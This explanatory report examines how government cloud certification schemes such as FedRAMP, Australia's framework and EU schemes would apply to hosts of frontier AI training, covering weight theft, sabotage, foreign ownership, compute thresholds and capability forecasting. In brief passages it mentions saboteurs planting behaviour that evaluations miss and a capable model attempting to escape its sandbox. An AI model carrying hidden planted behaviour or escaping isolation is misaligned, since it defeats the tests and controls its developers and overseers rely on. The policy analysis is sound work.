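# Government security certification for cloud providers that host frontier AI training

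## What a cloud security certificate is, and why frontier training fits it badly

A cloud security certificate is a government's finding that a particular computing service meets a set of security requirements, usually at one of several grades. Governments issue these certificates so that agencies renting computing from private companies don't each have to inspect every data centre. The US scheme is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. It launched a rewritten rulebook in June 2026. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rulebook becomes mandatory for everyone in the scheme on 1 January 2027. Australia's scheme is the Hosting Certification Framework. It covers data centre and cloud companies that host sensitive government data, whole-of-government systems, or systems at the classification level PROTECTED, according to the Australian Department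 of Home Affairs' *Framework overview*.

Frontier AI models, the most capable yet built, are stored in data centres, and a thief can steal one by copying the right files. A government might therefore want to certify the companies that host the training of these models, much as it certifies the companies that host its own records. How this certification would work is still largely undecided.

### Who does what

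The cloud provider supplies the computing infrastructure that carries out the work its customers specify. Frontier AI companies have partnered with cloud providers to get access to the newest hardware (Atlantic Council, 2026). The developer is the company that trains the model, and it may rent from a provider or own its data centres. The certifying authority is a government body that grants, changes and withdraws certificates. An assessor examines whether the provider meets the requirements. The government customer is the agency that wants to put its data on the service.

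In practice, the assessor and the certifying authority are not always separate. FedRAMP (2026) defines itself as the final assessor, although private firms that it recognises usually examine the service first. In Australia, the certifying authority may do the whole assessment with its own staff.

A certificate also does not settle whether a customer should use a service, because each agency still decides that for itself. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people in and outside government wrongly took the old "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that risk had been accepted on behalf of every agency. That confusion is one reason for the new name, "certification". Under preview rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in May, an agency must complete its own authorisation before it uses a service, and must base that decision on the existing evidence. It may add security requirements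 only if its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need.

The developer has no part in the certification. Under the scheme, a company that rents ten thousand chips to train a model is an ordinary commercial customer of the provider.

### The life of a certificate

A provider that wants to sell computing and storage to US agencies first chooses a FedRAMP certification class and type. The four classes range from A (minimal assurance) to D (significant assurance). The two types are the older Rev5, which relies mainly on documented plans, and the newer 20x, which relies mainly on measured outcomes.

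Next the provider draws a boundary. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the boundary to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules are also meant to keep the boundary narrow, so that assessors do not waste time on components that make no difference. The certificate covers only the service inside the boundary, so a provider can hold a high-class certificate for one service and none for the machines in the next data hall.

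The next step is the assessment, which FedRAMP divides into verification (whether the provider implemented what it documented) and validation (whether the implementation produces the intended results). Assessors must check both on the running service by inspecting configurations, watching live processes and questioning engineers, since paperwork alone cannot prove that a safeguard works. For Classes B to D, FedRAMP (2026) calls for an independent assessment completed within the previous three months and a package of evidence that the provider itself has checked within the previous seven days. An assessor can update an older assessment by reviewing only what has changed since, but after nine months a new full assessment is needed. The provider must also apply in its own name. FedRAMP used to accept applications from assessors but found that this blurred who was responsible for the contents.

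Once FedRAMP issues the certificate, the provider must report regularly to its agency customers, and independent assessors normally return every year. A provider that neglects these duties can lose the certificate even if it has had no break-in. In the summer of 2026, FedRAMP tested the security inboxes that providers must keep open. Some providers did not answer, even after FedRAMP had looked for other contacts and asked their agency customers to help. FedRAMP (2026) gave them until 3 p.m. on 4 August to send a corrective action plan and set revocation for the following day. The threat of revocation is therefore credible, at least against a provider that doesn't respond. This case is weaker evidence of how an authority would treat a large host that its own agencies depend on.

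A certificate can also be reopened early, usually because of a "significant change". FedRAMP borrows an older federal definition of the term: a change likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system. Routine monthly patching counts as a significant change but causes little trouble. A "transformative" change, which brings substantive new risks, requires an in-depth assessment. A provider that wants a higher class has to apply for a new certification and meet all the requirements in advance.

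Australia achieves a similar result through a contract. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification steps* explains that a provider registers its interest and receives a pack that includes a Deed of Certification, a non-disclosure agreement and the control objectives. The assessment takes three to six months on average. Each service that passes gets its own identification number, which agencies can check when they buy. The certificate has no expiry date, according to the department's *Government Customers*, but the provider undergoes a review every year and must report any "Relevant Change" that may harm the Commonwealth. These changes include a new board, a new owner, altered security procedures and the sale of Australian land.

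### What a training run is

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Software combines an input with the weights to produce an output. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random and the output is noise. The training software then feeds in data, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The model's abilities come from these adjustments, not from anyone writing them in by hand, and some of them surprise the people who run the training.

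Frontier training runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic it requires. Graphics processors are the best known. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes networks that connect tens of thousands of these chips, which must keep exchanging the adjustments they calculate so that the cluster behaves as one system. At this scale hardware breaks daily and sometimes hourly, and losing a single machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks.

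Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, so that they can restart from the latest one after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that these checkpoints are also portable copies of the model. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The checkpoint of a run in progress is bigger because it also holds bookkeeping for the training software, but a thief can leave that part behind. A run that saves its state frequently may leave many such copies in storage.

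Pre-training, the long first stage, usually teaches a language model to predict the next fragment of text. In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program, and the training software strengthens the behavior that led to success. This stage can bring out abilities that the pre-trained model did not reliably show. Developers measure a model's abilities with evaluations, which are tests run on particular checkpoints. Some measure ordinary skills and others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. An evaluation can detect an ability only after a checkpoint has it. It may also understate the danger, since a model can fail a test and later pass it with better instructions or tools.

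### Where the fit fails

Government schemes start from information that already exists. In the US, a security category is based on the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. An Australian agency chooses a certification level based on the classification and sensitivity of its data and its own risk assessment. A tax office can do this before it signs a contract because it already has the tax returns and knows roughly what would happen if they leaked.

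The certification scheme requires an estimate of how much harm a theft would do, and a developer cannot give a good one on the first day of a training run. At that point the new weights are worthless, and only the training data and the code are worth stealing. Some months later the weights may be the most valuable asset in the building, but their value depends on abilities that nobody could specify at the start.

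The developer can guess what the next model will be like from earlier models and the planned amount of computation, and a cautious developer could ask for the highest tier from the outset. Whether that is sensible depends on how good the guesses are and how much the extra protection costs. There is some precedent for rating data by its future sensitivity, since Australia's framework already instructs agencies to assess how likely the sensitivity of their data is to change over time.

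The duties that follow certification, though, mostly concern changes in the host. Almost every item on Australia's list of Relevant Changes is a change in the host's people, owners, procedures or property. The last item covers any other circumstance that may adversely affect security or operations, and might be stretched to include a model that suddenly becomes dangerous. FedRAMP's significant change is likewise a change that affects the system's posture. Suppose that between one checkpoint and the next, a model in training becomes much better at finding flaws in software. The host's security measures are the same as before, but more people might now want to break in. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's analysis, the threat will rise as models become more capable.

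Timing is also a problem, since a training run of several weeks could begin and end during a single Australian assessment. Guo and Tomlinson similarly criticize auditing in general for relying on snapshots of AI systems that keep changing. They want automated, real-time logging wherever data moves, but the Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate computing may be infeasible at the data rates of a training cluster. Guo and Tomlinson add that the logging must not slow the computation down.

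A simpler problem would remain even if everyone could predict capabilities perfectly. FedRAMP exists to protect the government's data. In its rules, "federal customer data" means only data owned by federal agency customers, and both the boundary and the duty to report incidents depend on that term. A reportable incident is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of that data. If an intruder copied a private developer's checkpoint from a provider with a Class D certificate and touched nothing else, the theft would not be a reportable incident under this definition. The answer could well be different if the intruder came in through management systems that also control the agencies' machines, but then the developer's model would be protected only because it shares those systems with federal data.

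Finally, the requirements were not designed for AI training. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed widely used security standards and found that they do not treat weights and checkpoints as critical assets in their own right and provide no common terms for events such as the poisoning of a training run. The survey covered only data centres with one owner and one tenant. Rented clusters are presumably harder to secure, because the developer has to trust someone else's administrators. The Foundation also found that the existing standards work well in the settings they were designed for and that much of their content carries over to AI training, so it recommends adapting the strictest US federal baseline rather than starting afresh. The controls look easier to fix than the timing of the rating or the question of whose data counts.

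### Security of the host and safety of the model

A cloud security certificate covers protection against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. It provides very little evidence about whether a model is safe to release. A developer could train a model in a data centre that no intelligence service can penetrate, then sell access to it even though it helps customers make weapons. Certifying the model's safety would require examining what it does, what users can get out of it and which safeguards hold when they try, and data centre assessors have no special competence in that work.

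The two do depend on each other. Evaluations of the model give the best evidence of how strongly the host needs to guard it. But someone who sabotages a training run can make those evaluations worthless by planting behaviour that the tests do not trigger. A developer's safeguards on a released product do not constrain a stolen copy, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the safeguards or remove them through further training.

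Developers often use a sandbox, an isolated workspace on the host's machines, to test models that act on computers. Guo and Tomlinson list escape from such isolation among the threats to AI data centres, but they have a malicious human in mind. A sufficiently capable model that tried to escape would have to get through the same barriers, so a sensible certificate for training hosts would have to cover escape attempts by both people and models.

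### Whether any government certifies hosts for frontier training

As of early October 2026, no government appears to run a certification scheme specifically for providers that host frontier training, though a classified arrangement or a small pilot could easily escape public notice.

The United States has published unfinished work on the underlying standards. NIST (2026) issued an agenda for a workshop on 22 and 23 July, which it described as part of its effort to develop standards for secure AI data centres. The agenda included a security standard framework for these data centres from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a NIST unit. It also listed a talk presenting a standard for Security Level 3 from the research organisation RAND, and another presenting additional controls for Level 5. These levels belong to a five-level RAND scale that grades the protection of model weights by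 the strength of attacker it should withstand. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson, on which public comment closed on 25 September, covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a companion effort.

Even a finished standard would supply only the criteria for an assessor to check. Somebody would still need the authority to grant and revoke the certificate, and NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies.

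## What the tiers measure in existing government schemes

Most schemes that certify cloud services sort them into tiers, but the tiers measure different things, so a scheme's top tier is not necessarily the most secure. The United States used to grade services by the harm a loss would do, and now grades them by how much evidence the provider supplies. Australia grades how much say the government has over who owns and controls the provider. The EU's certification law grades protection by the strength of the attacker it is meant to withstand, and a newer EU proposal grades independence from foreign control.

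A company that hosts frontier training could therefore reach the top tier of one scheme and still be weak on what another measures. The most important dangers here are theft of the weights, sabotage of the training run, and a foreign government gaining control of the host through its owners or the laws that bind it.

### The older US levels: harm from a loss

Until May 2026, FedRAMP labelled services Low, Moderate or High. The labels came from a federal standard called FIPS 199, under which an agency rates the harm it would suffer from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong person reads the information), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (nobody can get at it). FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains that a second standard, FIPS 200, then gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings:

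overall level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

Nearly 80% of certified services were at the Moderate level. According to FedRAMP's *Important Considerations*, this level suits services where a loss would have serious adverse effects, such as significant operational damage, financial loss, or nonphysical harm to individuals.

The three ratings carry over to a training run quite well. Theft of the weights is a loss of confidentiality, sabotage is a loss of integrity, and a power failure is a loss of availability. A developer might rate theft and sabotage as high but an outage as only moderate, because it can restart from a checkpoint. The overall level would then be high, and the host would start from the high baseline of safeguards for all three, including backup arrangements that the run may not need. FIPS 200 reduces this problem by allowing agencies to tailor the safeguards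 afterwards. A scheme for training hosts could avoid it by keeping the three ratings separate.

A harm rating for a frontier model would have to count harm to people who have no dealings with the developer or the host, because they would probably suffer much of the damage if the model were stolen. The rating reflects how much protection the information needs, not whether a particular host provides it or who owns that host.

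### Which class replaced which level

FedRAMP (2026) replaced the labels Low, Moderate and High with Classes A to D on its public Marketplace on 4 May, seven weeks before it released the Consolidated Rules. Outside accounts of the change disagree. *FedRAMP 20x Certification* (2026), a page by the compliance software company Secureframe, matches Low to Class A, Moderate to Class B and High to Class C.

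That is one letter out. In its own table of Marketplace designations, FedRAMP matches the older categories and the new classes as follows:

| Older category | New class |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP Ready (a preliminary status) | Class A |
| Low | Class B |
| Moderate | Class C |
| High | Class D |

Other FedRAMP documents give the same mapping. FedRAMP (2026) listed each of the ten services that had failed its July inbox test as either "Class B (Low)" or "Class C (Moderate)". A week later, FedRAMP (2026) described Class B as an updated version of Low and said that Class C replaces Moderate. Anyone who relied on the mistaken version would think a Class C service had met the old High requirements.

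The table converts a provider's old label into a new one, but FedRAMP's guidance warns agencies not to treat the classes as one-for-one replacements for Low, Moderate and High. The warning concerns the agency's own system, which still gets a Low, Moderate or High rating under FIPS 199. A Class B certificate is adequate for most low-impact systems, and for some moderate or high ones if the agency adds its own safeguards. Class C covers most low and moderate systems and some high ones. Class D covers most systems at any level, but not those that process classified information.

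In its January 2026 proposal for new labels, FedRAMP noted that agencies regularly used services in systems rated higher or lower than the service's label, and it encouraged them to do so. The proposal had six numbered levels, while the final scheme has four lettered classes. Levels 4 and 6, which have no equivalent in the final scheme, were for providers that had gone a year without corrective action and had followed nearly all of FedRAMP's recommendations, so they would have graded a provider's record as well as its paperwork.

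FedRAMP's *RFC-0032 Offerings By Government*, an August 2026 proposal for services that federal agencies run for each other, used the same conversion from Low, Moderate and High to B, C and D. When FedRAMP reported the outcome in November, it also announced a pilot of a new Class G, so the scheme may gain another letter.

### What a FedRAMP class measures

FedRAMP says explicitly that a class measures assurance, not security. Assurance here means the information a provider commits to supplying so that agencies can judge the service for themselves. FedRAMP says that many services with world-class security choose Class A or B because they don't want to pay for the extra reporting. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gets the class letters right but says that the classes represent the level of security a service provides.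 Most readers would probably assume the same.

In FedRAMP's newer 20x type of certification, more assurance means more automated checking. Providers report against Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of capability such as restricting network traffic or logging changes. A Class B provider should have at least one automated method of checking each indicator, a Class C provider must have at least two, and a Class D provider must have at least four.

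Class A requires much less. A provider can base its application on a SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial audit of whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It has to address only seven of the indicators and can skip the fresh independent assessment that the other classes require. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges concerns about the quality of SOC 2 audits, but FedRAMP accepts the audits because it intends Class A for low-risk pilots and expects providers to move to a higher class.

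The classes also differ in how quickly a provider must report incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a Class D provider has 15 minutes to make its first report of a more serious incident affecting federal data. A Class A or B provider has up to one business day if the expected effect on customers is minimal.

A service's class seems to be some guide to its security, although FedRAMP called the classes "unrelated to the overall security" of a service in its May preview of the rules. Under the older Rev5 type, each of Classes B to D has its own list of required controls, and FedRAMP says the classes loosely align with the federal baselines for low, moderate and high systems. The high baseline contains many more controls than the low one. Extra automated checks should also make a service safer, since they give the provider more chances to notice a fault. FedRAMP tells agencies they may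 use the classes to gauge roughly how much a provider has invested in security.

It is safer to treat a high class as modest evidence of good security and a low class as hardly any evidence of bad security. The inbox test gives a small reason not to expect too much even of the middle class, Class C (formerly Moderate). Seven of the ten services whose providers never answered were in Class C, which is roughly what one would expect if class made no difference, since Moderate services make up nearly 80% of the total. Ten cases are too few to show much, though, and providers that held a Moderate certificate before May were simply relabelled Class C.

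Frequent automated checks suit a training run better than an annual audit does, but no FedRAMP class specifies which attackers a service can withstand. Automated checks might confirm that a firewall is configured as intended without showing that it would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### Who can get the highest US class

The highest class is also hard for a specialist training host to obtain, even if its security is excellent. Under the 2026 rules, the only route to Class D is Rev5 certification with an agency sponsor. The sponsor must review the service and sign its own authorisation before FedRAMP will consider the application. A provider whose only customers are AI developers has no agency to sponsor it.

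The newer 20x type does not yet help, because FedRAMP designed it for services that run on another company's certified infrastructure. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a proposal from September 2026, says the early phases postponed a route for "the rare services that operate their own physical infrastructure". Companies that build large training clusters usually run such services. A provider that rents its building would still count as "self-hosted" under the proposed definition if it takes full responsibility for the physical infrastructure.

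FedRAMP plans to open 20x to self-hosted services in its rules for 2027. It will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If the new rules are late, a provider that runs its own data centres could have no way to enter the scheme.

The September proposal also sketched a tougher Class D under 20x, for federal work in which a security failure could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life. After the pilot, a provider would need six months at Class C without corrective action before it could apply. A service running on another company's infrastructure would need that infrastructure to be in Class D too. This requirement makes sense for AI training, where a developer's well-protected software may run in a data centre that someone else operates.

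The proposal would also add a set of indicators on foreign ownership, control or influence. Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a page by a firm that assesses providers, reports that a fuller draft published in October changed the details and would accept infrastructure in Class C as well. Under that draft, the provider would track foreign ownership, and each agency would decide whether it was acceptable. So even on foreign ownership, FedRAMP would ask for more information without setting a limit. Lazarus Alliance also reports that the pilot has been delayed to January 2027. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certificate in Class C, the class below, only on 2 November 2026.

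### Australia: a hold over the owner

Ownership is a main subject of certification under Australia's Hosting Certification Framework. The framework's *Service Providers* page describes three levels: Strategic, Assured and Uncertified. Providers need not apply for the Uncertified level, which offers minimal protection. Agencies may use an uncertified provider for non-sensitive data, or where their own risk assessment allows it.

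A provider certified as Assured faces financial penalties if it makes significant changes to its ownership, control or operations that may increase the risk to its government customers. Strategic, the higher level, lets the government set conditions on who owns and controls the provider. It also requires more reporting and carries larger penalties for the cost of moving customers elsewhere after a breach. The government expects most of its agencies to want Strategic hosting.

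The published readiness guide gives one list of requirements and does not divide it between the two certified levels. Low-risk entities must own most of the company, and the people who direct it must make decisions consistent with Australia's interests. The provider must account for risks from the owners of its land and buildings, from foreign companies in its supply chain (including those that supply water, gas and backup power), and from its cleaning contractor. Staff who can enter secure areas or reach government data need security clearances. The provider must also meet technical requirements, such as protecting data in storage, in transit and during processing. In the published description, Strategic and Assured differ in how much the government can demand and how much a breach would cost the provider.

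The Australian levels include ownership conditions that directly address the risk of a fund with ties to a hostile state buying a training host halfway through a run. Nothing in a current FedRAMP class addresses that risk. The Australian levels are less useful against theft by outsiders. Vetting staff and owners blocks some ways of getting the weights, but the level doesn't grade how well the provider resists hackers. Penalties also work better for ordinary hosting than for frontier models. If a provider changes hands, the money can pay for moving an agency's records to another host, but it cannot recover a copy of the weights that the new owner has already made.

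Another problem is that certification may not cover the part of the data centre that the developer uses. A data centre can qualify by setting aside an enclave for government work, provided that the enclave has a clear perimeter and meets the physical security standards. The provider must show that it keeps government data separate from everyone else's, so in a shared building, a private developer's training cluster would normally be outside the perimeter. The framework does require providers to show that people and organisations on Australia's sanctions list have no access to the facility, which would protect the developer as well.

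Only data centre and cloud companies that serve Australian government customers directly can apply, so this scheme too would exclude a host that works only for AI developers. The levels may also change, because the department is reforming the framework. It has paused new registrations from 3 November 2025 until the reform is finished, although existing certificates continue. Strategic certification has one benefit outside government contracts, which is an exemption from the risk management programme that Australia's critical infrastructure law would otherwise require.

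### The EU: the strength of the attacker

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 set up a common system for certifying digital products and services, with three assurance levels called basic, substantial and high. The Act defines the upper two by the kind of attacker they are meant to guard against. The substantial level covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and the high level covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources.

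The examination becomes more demanding at each level. At the basic level, an assessor must at least review the technical documentation. At substantial, the assessor also checks for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether the security functions work. At high, the assessor adds penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Certification is voluntary unless another EU or national law makes it compulsory.

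Of the tiers described here, these come closest to measuring what a developer needs to know about theft and sabotage. Like RAND's Security Levels, they grade protection by the attacker it is meant to withstand. But "significant skills and resources" could describe a capable criminal gang as well as a major intelligence service, and the difference matters a great deal when the target is a frontier model. A scheme for training hosts would have to divide the top level further.

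The Act only provides the framework, and each kind of product or service needs its own scheme. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a draft scheme for cloud services, known as EUCS, in December 2020. The draft uses the three levels, but the EU has not adopted it, largely because of a dispute over sovereignty, which here means freedom from control by governments and companies outside the EU.

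Later drafts required providers at the top of the scale to have their headquarters in the EU and to be out of reach of foreign law. France was the leading supporter. The argument for this requirement is that good technical security does not stop a provider from obeying its own government. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, allows American authorities to demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored in Europe. The Netherlands and several other countries objected that the rule would exclude the largest cloud companies for reasons unrelated to their technical security. A draft circulated in March 2024 dropped the requirement.

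France's SecNumCloud scheme, which a provider either passes or fails, limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together. These limits are more precise than Australia's requirement that low-risk entities own most of the company, but they don't account for risk, so they treat investors from close allies outside the EU the same as investors from hostile states.

The European Commission has since moved towards separating the two questions. In January 2026 it proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act that would keep certification and add a separate mechanism for non-technical risks in supply chains, such as a supplier's exposure to a hostile government. On 3 June it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which has four levels of sovereignty for cloud services. Neither proposal can become law until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on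 a text.

Separate scales for defences and foreign control would suit training hosts, because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. A provider can improve weak defences, but even one with excellent defences may hand over the weights if a foreign government with authority over it orders it to. Which governments count as foreign depends on who issues the certificate. An American host training an American developer's model raises no concern about foreign control for the US government, but the same host could score badly on a European scale.

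### How the gradings compare

For theft and sabotage, it is most useful to grade how strong an attacker the provider can withstand. It also helps to grade the evidence, since a claim to withstand a skilled attacker is worth little if nobody checks it during the training run. Ownership and legal control need a separate grade because the other two would not reveal them. None of these schemes grades all three separately, and a certificate for training hosts probably should.

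The relevance ratings in the table are judgements about how each grading would apply to frontier training. None of the schemes was written for that purpose.

| Scheme | Tiers | What the tiers grade | Weight theft | Sabotage | Foreign control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP levels (until May 2026) | Low, Moderate, High | Harm to an agency from a loss | Shows how much protection is needed, through confidentiality | Shows how much protection is needed, through integrity | None |
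| FedRAMP classes (current) | A, B, C, D | Amount, frequency and quality of evidence | Indirect: helps reveal failed safeguards | Indirect, for the same reason | None now; proposed reporting for 20x Class D |
| Australia's Hosting Certification Framework (new registrations paused in November 2025) | Uncertified, Assured, Strategic | Government's hold over ownership, control and operations | Partial: owners and staff, not hackers | Partial, for the same reason | Direct |
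| EU Cybersecurity Act and draft EUCS (cloud scheme not adopted) | Basic, substantial, high | Strength of the attacker | Direct, but the top level is too broad | Direct, with the same limit | None, after the 2024 draft dropped it |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act (proposed) | Four sovereignty levels | Independence from control outside the EU | Only where a foreign government or owner could demand the weights | Only where a foreign government or owner could interfere | Direct |
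| France's SecNumCloud | Pass or fail | Technical security, plus limits on foreign ownership | Direct, but ungraded | Direct, but ungraded | Direct, but ungraded |

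## Choosing a tier before the model's capabilities are known

If a government assigned training hosts to tiers by the strength of attacker they can withstand, someone would still have to choose the tier for each training run before the model exists. At that point the developer knows how much computation it plans to use, what its previous model could do, and which abilities it has promised to treat as dangerous. It can also forecast how the new model will score on standard tests. Several governments attach legal duties to the amount of computation, but none appears to use any of this information to choose a host's tier.

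### The legal thresholds

Laws measure training computation in operations, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The model then counts as a systemic risk, and its developer has extra obligations. The Commission can also put a model in this category for its capabilities or impact, regardless of computation, and must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

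Two American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

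Both state laws apply to a developer that has started training and "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to cross the threshold. A developer can therefore fall under either law on the first day of a run because of its plans. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that, under the recitals of the EU AI Act, developers should similarly know before a model is finished that it will cross the threshold, since training takes so much planning.

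California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions behind the state's threshold. The department must consider how well a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether an outsider could verify the answer. A rule for choosing a host's tier should meet the same criteria.

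None of these thresholds sets a level of security. SB 53 requires a large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish how it protects unreleased weights, but lets the developer choose the protections. The New York law places no duties on companies that only host other developers' models, because they are not "frontier developers" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

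Compute does have one great advantage, which is that a host can estimate it from the contract. As an illustration, take a cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and assume the run gets 40% of that speed in practice:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

This cluster would pass the EU's threshold in about two weeks and the American one in about five months. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would pass the American threshold in a month. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that providers can probably also tell from information they already hold that a customer is training a large model, and how much computation it has used. Providers cannot check whether the developer ran a particular evaluation unless they can see the developer's code and data.

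### How well compute tracks danger

More computation generally makes a better model, but there are now important exceptions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less computation than its predecessor, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch is confident that GPT-5 used less, but unsure of the exact numbers. The comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

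Changes in the later stages of training explain this. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much computation on pre-training as on everything after it. Researchers then found better ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could now need only $20 million of pre-training, with later training still at $2 million.

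A tier rule based on compute alone would therefore have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Epoch notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Models improved a great deal over that period, so a compute threshold would also have missed most of the improvement.

This may have been a temporary phase. By one estimate Epoch cites, developers were increasing the computation for reasoning training tenfold every four months, which couldn't last much longer than a year because the later stages of training would soon take up much of the budget. Epoch expected total training computation to start growing again after that, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5. If so, compute will again separate the largest runs from the rest, though it would still be a poor way to rank runs of similar size.

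Developers can also reach frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four routes that earlier researchers identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model after training it, and using much more computation when the model answers questions. The state laws partly close the fine-tuning route by adding the computation used in later training to the original run's total. What to count is less clear when a large model generates training data for a small one. Epoch asks whether the small model's total should include the computation used to train the large one.

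Hosts have particular reason to consider the computation used to run a model, because the legal thresholds don't count it. A model often does better when it runs longer on a problem or makes more attempts, so the danger from stolen weights depends partly on how many chips the thief has. The attackers with the most chips are likely to be states, which the highest tiers would be meant to stop.

Compute is more useful for deciding which runs need a closer look than for deciding their tier. Assigning a low tier to a planned run above 10^26 operations should require justification, and smaller runs should not get a low tier automatically.

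### Forecasting test scores

Developers forecast a model's performance by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. These curves quite reliably predict loss, the average error that pre-training is meant to reduce. Predicting particular skills is harder, and researchers disagree about how much harder.

The more optimistic evidence comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. They tested the models on twelve common benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and coding, and found that one simple formula fitted the scores:

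−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. C is the training computation, and the researchers estimate A and α separately for each benchmark. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q approaches 100%. The researchers fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions missed by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on the worst-predicted benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems.

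Two details limit what this means for security. The largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 2,500 times less than California's threshold. The researchers also excluded results less than 5 points above random guessing when fitting the formula, because those scores were too noisy, which is sensible for ordinary benchmarks. But a certifying authority would most want forecasts of abilities that smaller models do not show at all, such as planning and carrying out a complete attack on a company's network, and there would be no usable scores for fitting the formula to those abilities.

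Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from other researchers' data. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly. Results also depended on the experimental set-up. On a test of common sense, one research group's models improved smoothly with scale while another group's scores rose and fell, although the two groups had used some of the same training data.

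These findings are compatible because the Apple team controlled its models, data and methods and chose popular tests, while Lourie and colleagues combined work from different projects and a wider range of tasks. A developer forecasting its own next model is closer to the Apple team's position, and it has private results from much larger runs. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on a coding test from models that used about a thousandth of its computation. A developer can therefore probably forecast results on familiar tests reasonably well, but there is much less reason to trust its forecast of an unfamiliar dangerous ability.

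Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, add further uncertainty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). The researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and closely predicted its performance at 100,000. This result is useful, but it extrapolates only by a factor of two, on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning has no predictive methods comparable to those for pre-training.

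Skills that spread from one subject to another are harder to forecast. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics and fitted curves to their scores in mathematics and coding. The curves fitted the mathematics scores more closely (an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect) than the coding scores (0.88). A curve that levels off near a ceiling and one that keeps rising steadily fitted the mathematics scores almost equally well. The two curves give similar predictions within the range of the data, but their predictions could differ greatly for a run ten times larger.

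*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that, on most tasks, pre-training computation is a stable guide to the best scores developers can reach after post-training. Mathematical reasoning is an exception, because better methods keep raising the scores developers can get from the same computation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says that particular skills are still hard to predict reliably.

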